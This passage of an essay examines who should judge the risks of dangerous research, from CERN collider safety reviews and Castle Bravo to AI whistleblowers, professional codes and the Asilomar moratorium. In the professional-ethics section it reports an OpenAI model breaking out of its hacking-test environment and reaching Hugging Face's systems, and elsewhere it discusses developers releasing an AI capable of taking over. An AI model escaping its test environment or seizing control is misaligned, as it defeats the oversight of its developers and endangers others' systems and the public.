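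That standard is extremely strict, and Kent conceded that counting the benefits of the research might allow more risk. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard that would accept a risk lower than the chance of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion each year. Kent answered that an unavoidable natural danger doesn't normally entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths on the grounds that everyone dies eventually.

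I find Kent more convincing on who should set the limit on acceptable risk than on what it should be. The laboratories chose the assessors, who then used their own ideas of what risk was acceptable, and these may not match those of the public or of professional risk analysts. Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

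Kent was fairly close to being such an expert. He understood the physics and belonged to neither panel, though he wasn't completely detached, because CERN had helped to fund his work. His example weakens Vermeule's objection, because the main mistake he found could be seen with simple multiplication. Reviewers needed specialist knowledge to judge whether strangelets could exist, but not to judge whether 120 expected deaths was acceptable.

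### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN reviewed safety again before opening a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2008. Four of the five members of its safety group, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, worked at CERN. The fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at a research institute in Moscow. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council then endorsed the group's report.

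This time the public worried mostly about black holes. Physicists had expected any that formed to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody had observed. Some had proposed using the LHC to test the prediction. Critics reasonably asked why anyone should risk the Earth on an unconfirmed prediction.

The safety group therefore gave a second argument in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). If the LHC could make black holes that did not evaporate, cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years, and some would have become trapped inside dense stars such as white dwarfs. Black holes that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars, but astronomers still see such stars. The group concluded that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger".

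The second argument was a real improvement, which shows that assessors with an obvious interest can respond well to criticism, but these assessors needed somebody to criticise them first.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a problem that would remain even if every assessor were disinterested. They gave a formula for the weakness in tiny figures like Fouchier's, which hold only if the argument behind them is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

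P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the risk if the report's argument is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right. The second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. The total can never be lower than the second part, however small the risk calculated in the report.

In Fouchier's case, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error was enough to outweigh his estimate. That error rate isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The CERN panel's argument about RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would still have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

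The argument from the Earth's survival did turn out to have a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion each year. But RHIC had already been running for five years. Merton's system had worked, in that outsiders read a published argument and improved it, but too late to have prevented any harm.

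*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a more extreme example, in which Mangano, of the LHC safety group, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40 at an Oxford conference. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of the actual risk.

The weakness in Ord and colleagues' method is that it requires the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which they admit nobody really knows. For the LHC, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, which they think would be overly bold to assume without a substantive argument.

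A physicist could reply that a flawed proof of safety doesn't make the Earth likely to explode. If she puts the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a billion, the LHC's expected death toll is less than a thousandth of one person. At 1%, it is 6,500. Like Fouchier's factor for his sealed cabinets, this chance has to be estimated by judgement, which an assessor's hopes and fears can easily affect.

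Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that without any mechanism connecting pencils to disasters, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. A small risk can also become acceptable as independent arguments for safety accumulate, as they did with black holes. To reduce bias, they suggest that one team assess the risk objectively while another argues that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other. This applies Merton's idea before an experiment instead of after it.

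A possible error in the argument matters much less when the stated risk is already high. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, a small chance of a flaw in the reasoning barely changes the total. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the worry that tiny probabilities will dictate decisions, observing that the risks people claim for AI are "very far from tiny".

### Castle Bravo

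The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 shows that experts can be badly wrong even when they have nothing to gain from the error. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the expected yield as 6 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8.

The designers had discounted one form of lithium, lithium-7, but it turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels fusion, much faster than they had thought possible. According to Nielsen, the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused many deaths, though the number is disputed. One of the dead was a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

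The designers understood the general theory of the reactions but left one reaction out of their model. They badly wanted the right answer, because predicting the yield was part of their job and some of their colleagues were nearby. An outside panel that shared their beliefs about lithium would have approved the same yield estimate. Correcting it would have required a measurement or someone who doubted the assumption about lithium-7.

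Nielsen is glad that physicists were wrong about the lithium and not about igniting the atmosphere. The lithium mistake is a reason to put the chance of a flaw in such calculations well above one in a million, even when outstanding scientists are trying hard. It doesn't prove that the atmosphere calculation was unreliable, because the two dealt with different reactions.

### A judge who doesn't favour humans

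In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that some people at AI companies might accept human extinction because they are too impartial. This is nearly the opposite of most worries about judges, which concern people who care too much about themselves.

He argues against total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, whoever experiences it. If AI systems can have experiences, their happiness counts as much as anyone's under this view. There could also be far more of them than humans, and each might get more happiness than a human from the same electricity. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into happiness this efficiently a "utility monster". Total utilitarianism implies that such beings should get almost everything,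 even at humanity's expense.

Hendrycks worries about how utilitarians at AI companies would choose if protecting humanity meant giving up some chance of an enormous, happy population of AIs. He doesn't claim that they want people to die. But if the public voted to keep humans permanently in control, a utilitarian developer who thought this would waste most of the future's potential might release an AI capable of taking over, and accept some risk of extinction. If the benefit in the break-even formula includes the happiness of trillions of future minds, it can justify almost any risk to the people alive now.

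This is an objection to a moral theory, not to self-interest. The developer he imagines would lose her life and her shares in a disaster and would gain nothing personally from the AIs' happiness, so she could fully satisfy Firth's third and fourth conditions. The usual remedies for a conflict of interest would not solve the problem. Anthropic, for example, has trustees who own no shares in the company, but a person without shares can still be a utilitarian.

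Hendrycks's evidence about how many developers think this way is thin. His figures come from one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages between leading figures at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. These ties don't show what these people would do if human survival and total happiness conflicted.

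In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. A utilitarian can also want humans to stay in charge because AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. Another commenter argued that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's happiness, so a utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to avoid losing control of it, though a third doubted that this was obvious.

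A different complaint was that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied about slavery. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. A commenter objected that this could justify favouring one's own sex or race, and that the paper proposing Eigenism seems to give a family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

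Someone can also support giving AIs power without putting their interests above ours. In *Against Against Handover*, published in October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander rejects "successionism", the belief that AIs should replace humans or override their interests, but finds it plausible that well-designed AIs might govern in humanity's interests better than human politicians do. Amodei has disavowed handing control to AI, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that his earlier writing and his colleagues' statements suggest otherwise. Even if Williams is right, it doesn't follow that Amodei would accept extinction.

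Being impartial between humanity and other minds doesn't by itself lead to Hendrycks's conclusion. An impartial judge can't ignore an AI's suffering merely because the AI isn't human, but to conclude that AIs should replace people, she must also believe that creating new happy minds can make up for killing existing ones. Someone who counts only minds that already exist, as Bostrom did in his person-affecting calculation, can be impartial among them and still see no reason to replace eight billion people with a larger number of minds that don't exist yet.

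The conflict would be harder to avoid if many AIs that can suffer already existed. Their claims would be as real as ours, but nobody would know how to compare their happiness with ours, so a judge would have to make up how much each counts. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, the economist Noah Smith points out that no credible study has measured how a pig's suffering compares with a person's, although pigs have brains somewhat like ours. He also recalls a long period after a depression when he behaved as if he were angry or frightened but felt calm. If behaviour can be such a poor guide to another person's feelings, it is an even weaker guide to a machine's.

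People who would die in a disaster have a stake in the decision, and they don't have to be impartial about it. A tenant may refuse to leave her home even if a larger and happier family would enjoy it more. In the same way, humanity doesn't have to prove that its happiness is worth more than its replacements' before refusing to be replaced. Someone who decides on humanity's behalf is more like the tenant's lawyer than a neutral observer, and would betray the people she represents by agreeing to their replacement.

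Hendrycks suggests that the American government may eventually need to block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. That would mean judging employees by their philosophy, which they could easily hide, and it would give officials a reason to call inconvenient opinions extreme. A more modest step would be to ask anyone assessing a project's risks to publish two verdicts, one that counts the happiness of AIs that do not yet exist and one that does not. If the project is worth the risk only when those AIs are counted, the public should know that before the project starts.

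## What professional ethics asks of a researcher

Professional ethics consists of duties that people accept as members of an occupation, beyond those of ordinary law and private conscience. A lawyer, for example, must argue her client's case as well as she can even if she privately thinks he deserves to lose. Such duties could help with dangerous research because a person doesn't have to be impartial to carry them out. A researcher whose hopes have distorted her estimate of a risk can still obey a rule against hiding a bad test result.

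### What makes an occupation a profession

A profession requires people to show competence before they may practise. Its members owe a duty to the people they serve, even when breaking it would pay better. It also has sanctions, which usually include losing the right to practise. Medicine has all of these features, engineering has them in part, and frontier AI research has hardly any.

| | Doctor | Engineer | Frontier AI researcher |
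|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides who may practise | A licensing body | A licensing body, for some kinds of work | The employer |
| Main duty | To the patient | To the public, then the client | To the employer, under an ordinary contract |
| Worst professional penalty | Loss of licence | Loss of licence, for those who need one | Dismissal |

Unlike a doctor who loses her licence, an AI researcher who loses her job can do the same work for a competitor the following week. Her employer also decides what counts as misconduct, and may be angrier with someone who warns outsiders than with someone who is careless.

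The written codes differ less than the institutions behind them. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, also makes the public good its members' central concern. It requires them to assess the risks of their systems thoroughly and to report signs of danger. If their leaders do nothing, members may have to blow the whistle, though the drafters added that careless reports can also do harm.

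The ACM code also requires developers of machine learning systems whose future risks nobody can reliably predict to keep reassessing those risks while people use the system, or else not deploy it. This rule suits products that cause harm in customers' hands, but frontier AI can do damage before deployment, too early for the rule to prevent it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model in 2026 broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

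Neither code gives an acceptable probability of disaster. Engineers who put the public first still have to take some risk, because every bridge has some chance of falling down. Bridge designers can consult detailed standards that reflect many past collapses, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI. Two conscientious ACM members could therefore read the same code and disagree about whether to train a model. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but AI companies don't have to hire members.

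### Does AI development have the makings of a profession?

In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that it did not, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. Companies and governments had been publishing lists of ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medicine. Mittelstadt replied that principles work in medicine because of what surrounds them, and that AI development lacked four of those supports:

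- common aims and fiduciary duties, meaning duties to act in someone else's interest, as a trustee must for a child whose money she manages
- a long professional history that has produced shared norms of good practice
- proven methods for turning principles into everyday decisions
- legal and professional ways of holding people accountable.

A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, but an AI developer works for a company that may profit from something its users would be better off without. Mittelstadt doubted that a list of principles could make up for that difference.

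Accountability has changed the most since then. In September 2026, California set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks begin to set entry standards for inspectors but not for builders, who don't need to register to train a frontier model.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, tries to supply the missing duty. He observes that a developer controls how an AI assistant behaves and what it remembers, and that users cannot inspect its training but come to rely on it over weeks or months. This isn't enough to make the developer a fiduciary, since employers have similar power over their staff. Lange thinks an undertaking to act for the user makes the difference. The developer has in effect given one by designing the assistant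 to seem attentive and to present itself as acting for the user, whatever the terms of service state.

Developers would then owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Suppose a company trains its assistant to keep people chatting because longer conversations bring in more money. Under the duty of loyalty, the company would have to remove or neutralise the conflict of interest, or stop, even if no user had yet been harmed.

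Lange's proposal has no legal force, and legal scholars have long disputed whether digital services can be fiduciaries. It also doesn't address most of the problem of dangerous projects, because it covers only what a developer owes its users. A farmer who has never used an AI assistant has no such relationship with its developer, but an uncontrollable system would endanger her as much as any user. The duties also fall on whoever controls the system, usually a company, so they offer little guidance to a junior researcher who disagrees with her managers.

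### Wiener and Bridgman

Scientists argued about such choices long before AI companies existed. After the bombing of Hiroshima, a researcher at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of an old paper that would help with work on missiles. Wiener refused in a letter, which the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947 and *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* quotes at length. He wrote that supplying scientific information was no longer "a necessarily innocent act". In his view, the scientists who built the bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He did not expect to publish any more work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage.

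The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who had just won a Nobel Prize, took nearly the opposite position in his 1947 essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility*. He denied that scientists are responsible for how other people use their discoveries. Society as a whole chooses how to use a discovery, and he thought it unfair to make the discoverers police everyone else.

Bridgman's position is persuasive when a scientist could not have known what would follow. The botanist Arthur Galston did research that the American military later used to develop Agent Orange, a chemical weapon it sprayed in Vietnam. It would be harsh to blame him for the original work, but Galston still felt responsible for what came of it. He campaigned against the spraying, which President Nixon ended in 1970, and concluded that scientists should follow how their discoveries are used and try to keep those uses constructive.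 He had once believed he could avoid the problem by choosing harmless projects, but decided that people can misuse almost any finding.

Wiener's situation was different because he knew who wanted the paper and why. A person who sells petrol to a motorist isn't responsible for a later crash, but a person who sells it to a man asking how to burn down a house is responsible for the fire. Bridgman's defence also depends on the people who discover something being separate from those who use it. They are barely separate in frontier AI, where colleagues at a single company find a new training method, apply it and sell the result.

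Wiener conceded that the missile company could get his paper elsewhere with enough effort, so in refusing to supply it he could only "protest pro forma". He was still glad of the chance to raise the moral issue in public.

### If I don't, someone else will

Many people in Wiener's position would have sent the paper, for exactly that reason. The replaceability argument is the claim that taking part is acceptable because someone else would otherwise do the same work. For a researcher with an offer from a dangerous project, it runs as follows:

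1. If she refuses, someone else will do the work equally well and equally soon.
2. The project will therefore cause the same harm whether or not she takes part.
3. Taking part in a harmful project is wrong only if it makes the harm greater.
4. So she does nothing wrong by taking part.

The claim that someone else would do the job equally well is seldom quite true, since employers usually make their first offer to the person they think is best. Suppose 20 equally good engineers are building a system over two years, and that anyone who replaced one of them would work 90% as fast. One refusal delays the project by nearly four days, so each engineer can truthfully call her own effect tiny. But if all 20 refuse, the delay is about 81 days, provided that the company can find 20 replacements.

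If a researcher refuses a project, the next person asked may refuse too. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Hundreds of their employees then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged resistance to the military's pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers were trying to prevent their companies from taking Anthropic's place. A professional code can do the same on a larger scale, because a person who refuses then knows that her likely replacements have promised to refuse too.

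The moral premise, that only an increase in harm can make taking part wrong, is harder to accept than the claims about replacement. A locksmith who lets a burglar into a flat cannot excuse himself by saying that the locksmith next door would have done it. He acted wrongly even if the tenant would have lost the same jewellery either way. People who judge acts only by their results may accept that he did nothing wrong, but no one else will find the argument convincing.

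### If a worse person would take the job

In a variant of the argument, the substitute is worse than the researcher rather than equally good. In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job researching them and says that if George refuses, it will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this answer overlooked George's integrity, by which he meant a person's special connection to his own actions.

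Even someone who cares only about results should be suspicious of this reasoning, because a careful researcher can also be capable enough to speed up a risky project. Suppose an AI project has a 5% chance of ending in disaster. A conscientious researcher joins and catches mistakes that others would miss, which lowers the chance by 0.2 percentage points. She also speeds the project up, leaving less time for safety work, which raises the chance by 0.3 points. The chance of disaster is now 5.1%, even though she is more careful than anyone who could have replaced her.

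Whether a researcher's work does more good than harm depends on the job. Someone who works on detecting dangerous behaviour probably adds more safety than speed, while someone who works on making the next model more capable may do the reverse. Both might be more careful than whoever would replace them, but that is a good reason to do the job only if their work lowers the risk overall.

The belief that someone worse would take one's place is also flattering. Like Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, many researchers may think they are more careful than their peers, and they can't all be right. Fear of the replacement also makes the argument more convincing, even if the replacement would be no worse. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" there about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify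 pressing on.

Some people give no argument that their work does more good than harm. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) recalled meeting a senior person at an AI startup who thought AI had about a 50% chance of causing human extinction. Nielsen asked why they worked there, and they answered that in the meantime they got a nice house and car. This is one conversation, but Nielsen wrote that he had often met people with similar worries whose reasons for working on AI seemed self-serving.

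### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a good test of the replaceability argument because its factual claims were probably true of him. He joined the atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb and thought an Allied one would deter Hitler from using it. In 1944 it became clear that Germany would not build one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had also shocked him by remarking that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat asked to leave, and his superiors agreed.

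He can hardly have expected his departure to stop such an enormous project, and the first bomb exploded the following July. If the replaceability argument is right, he might as well have stayed.

But the argument only removes an objection to taking part, without giving anyone a reason to do so. Rotblat had one reason for building a terrible weapon, and when it no longer applied, he had no reason to stay, however little difference his leaving made. Someone who joins an AI company because a more reckless rival is ahead is in a similar position, and could decide on the first day what she will do if the rival falls behind.

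The argument also leaves out what else a person could do with the time. Rotblat turned to the medical uses of nuclear physics. He worked with the philosopher Bertrand Russell on the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a 1955 warning about nuclear weapons. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* credits these meetings with helping bring about the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

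If we ask whether someone else could have replaced Rotblat when he built bombs, it is only fair to ask the same about his work opposing them. Other scientists signed the manifesto, and someone else might have organised the meetings. He also didn't have to leave the bomb project in 1944 to do this work, since the physicist Leo Szilard worked on the bomb, petitioned against its use and later founded an arms control group. Still, far more physicists were willing to work on weapons than to spend decades negotiating about them, so Rotblat was probably harder to replace in arms control than in weapons research.

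### Speaking out and leaving

AI researchers who object to their company's work face Rotblat's choice, but their contracts may also stop them from explaining why. In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Most had worked at OpenAI, and six stayed anonymous. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in The Hill). They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism.

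One of the 13 was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had put his OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign such an agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company backed down after journalists reported this. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he explained that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. If a company lets its staff speak only after they have left, it loses the people most willing to criticise it, and the public hears from them when they no longer know what is happening inside.

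Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 attracted much more attention. He had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He called both companies irresponsible, but told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

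Journalists complained that Coxon gave too little detail. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg said he was not blowing the whistle because he had revealed no private information about specific wrongdoing, as Fortune (2026) reported. The complaint is fair about the companies' conduct, because readers can't check the accusation that "neither company is acting responsibly" without examples. But Coxon's main objection was to the project itself. A company can follow all its safety procedures and still be building something that nobody should build yet, and a person can argue this without leaked documents.

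According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon also asked researchers who stayed whether they were willing to start large training runs without fully understanding the resulting systems, and whether they would keep quiet because progress felt inevitable.

### Agreeing in public and staying

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of human extinction at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Newport found replies like this more shocking than the resignation.

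An engineer who thought a new bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing could not ethically approve it. Hubinger might answer that he is more like an engineer the owners have called in to strengthen a bridge already full of traffic. He didn't choose to open it, and walking away would make it no safer. This comparison fits safety research fairly well, but it fits work on making models more capable much less well, because that work adds traffic. It also weakens if the owners can cite the engineer's presence as a reason to keep the bridge open.

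Hubinger was candid, whatever one thinks of his decision to stay. Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language for the press. A professional code could require company staff to give the public the same estimate they give one another, without settling how dangerous AI is.

The need for such a rule became clearer on 5 October 2026, when Coxon and other former insiders testified to the New York City Council. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was. That may have been honest, since nobody has measured the risk. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reasonably points out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. But a company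 without an agreed figure can still survey its researchers and publish the range of their answers, which would tell the public more than saying it doesn't know.

In late September, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI could escape human control, released video testimonies from current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes several of them. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing "kind of blindfolded". Some participants complained that their employers celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Members of a profession can also gain standing among colleagues outside their company,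 which makes them less dependent on their employer's praise.

The testimonies show that some employees are worried enough to appear on camera under their own names, but not how common this worry is, because Palisade was looking for people with something to warn about. Its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, left Anthropic in 2022 and had decided by 2026 that the field needed people who could explain the danger to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would be better evidence of what insiders think.

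### What the law protects

Someone who reports a danger can lose her job, and a code of ethics alone can't restore it. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection and gave a different reason, which she disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues think this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still working there.

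Most American states protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. That helps little if the danger is legal, as many of the most serious AI risks are. The United States has a broader standard, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it applies only to government employees. The main protections available for AI staff by early November 2026 were narrower or unfinished:

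| Law | What a person can safely report | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage | Covers only some employees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, from 2 August 2026 | Some member states may be slow to apply it |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Breaches of federal AI law, security weaknesses, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Still a bill |

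Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed the list of employees it protects, so Winshell (2025) doubts, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that the law offers much. The European rules cover contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and people can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office. But according to AIWI, which publishes advice for AI whistleblowers, only people with contracts under EU law are protected from retaliation, so most staff in San Francisco would not be.

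The American bill has supporters in both parties. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed adding similar protections to the annual defence bill, which the Senate had not begun to debate by early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

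The bill would have helped an engineer who noticed beforehand that OpenAI's test environment was insecure and told the government. It might not cover a warning as general as Coxon's, because the danger has to be specific. That limit is reasonable, since a law that protected every gloomy prediction would make it hard to dismiss any employee who had made one.

Staff also need managers who listen. Lau and colleagues cite a September report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Protection from being fired would not have helped those employees if they kept their jobs but their managers still ignored the warnings.

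### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the largest joint statement by AI staff. They did not accuse anyone. They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

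They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and no signatory promised to stop or refuse any work. Dean Ball, who signed while at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan how to carry one out.

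The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later. Willison gives 1,324 by early August, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* gives roughly 1,400 in September. On the evening of 28 July, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The blogger thezvi reproduces these shares in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and they rely on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many of the employees who did not sign may never have seen the letter.

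Signing the letter took less courage than resigning. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, Dario Amodei signed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous in the copy of the list saved that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They may have wanted privacy, but if nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names from a request that their employers supported, many more would presumably hesitate to sign one that their employers opposed.

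The signatories had identified the same problem as the 20 engineers, who would achieve little by stopping alone but a lot by stopping together. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in Palisade's project, thinks the companies exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination. He thinks anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". The two positions are compatible, because a company could slow down somewhat on its own while asking for rules that would let everyone slow down more.

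### What a code could settle

A code for AI researchers could forbid them to hide dangerous test results or to give the public a lower estimate of the risk than they give their colleagues. It could protect a person who refuses to start a training run, and require her colleagues not to take her place until someone has examined her reasons. Almost none of this depends on agreement about how likely a disaster is, but the code would need sanctions, and AI companies would have to care whether the people they hire are in good standing.

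A professional code can govern researchers' conduct without settling whether a whole project should exist. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions but leaves each doctor free to support or oppose the death penalty. Voters and courts decide whether executions continue. A code for researchers could likewise require candour from both Coxon and Hubinger, who gave similar warnings in public, without specifying whether either should leave.

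A stricter code might bar researchers from any project that they think has more than a 1% chance of killing everyone. Hubinger and Nanda would then have to stop working on frontier AI, while colleagues who thought the danger was imaginary could continue. The rule would remove the people most likely to take precautions and give everyone else a reason to keep their estimates below 1%. To avoid these problems, someone other than the researcher would have to make the estimate.

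## Letting peers, committees or the public decide

A researcher's colleagues, a committee or the people in danger could make the final decision about her project's risks instead of her. All three approaches have been tried in biology and medicine. In the 1970s, scientists and then the residents of an American city separately judged the same kind of experiment.

### Biologists pause their own work

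In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him in alarm. Cobb (2025) relates in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg at first dismissed the worry, but talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later. He went ahead with a related experiment that interested him more, putting bacterial genes into the virus, and this work helped to win him a Nobel Prize.

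Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking everyone to stop two kinds of experiment with it, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. One kind gave bacteria a drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause, the first voluntary moratorium in science.

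The letter also called for a conference, which met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The organisers invited scientists who were doing such work or considering it, along with experts on its hazards. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The organisers drafted a statement on the third evening, and the participants debated each section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead if laboratories contained it properly, using both physical barriers and bacteria too weak to survive outside. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based largely on these ideas, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4.

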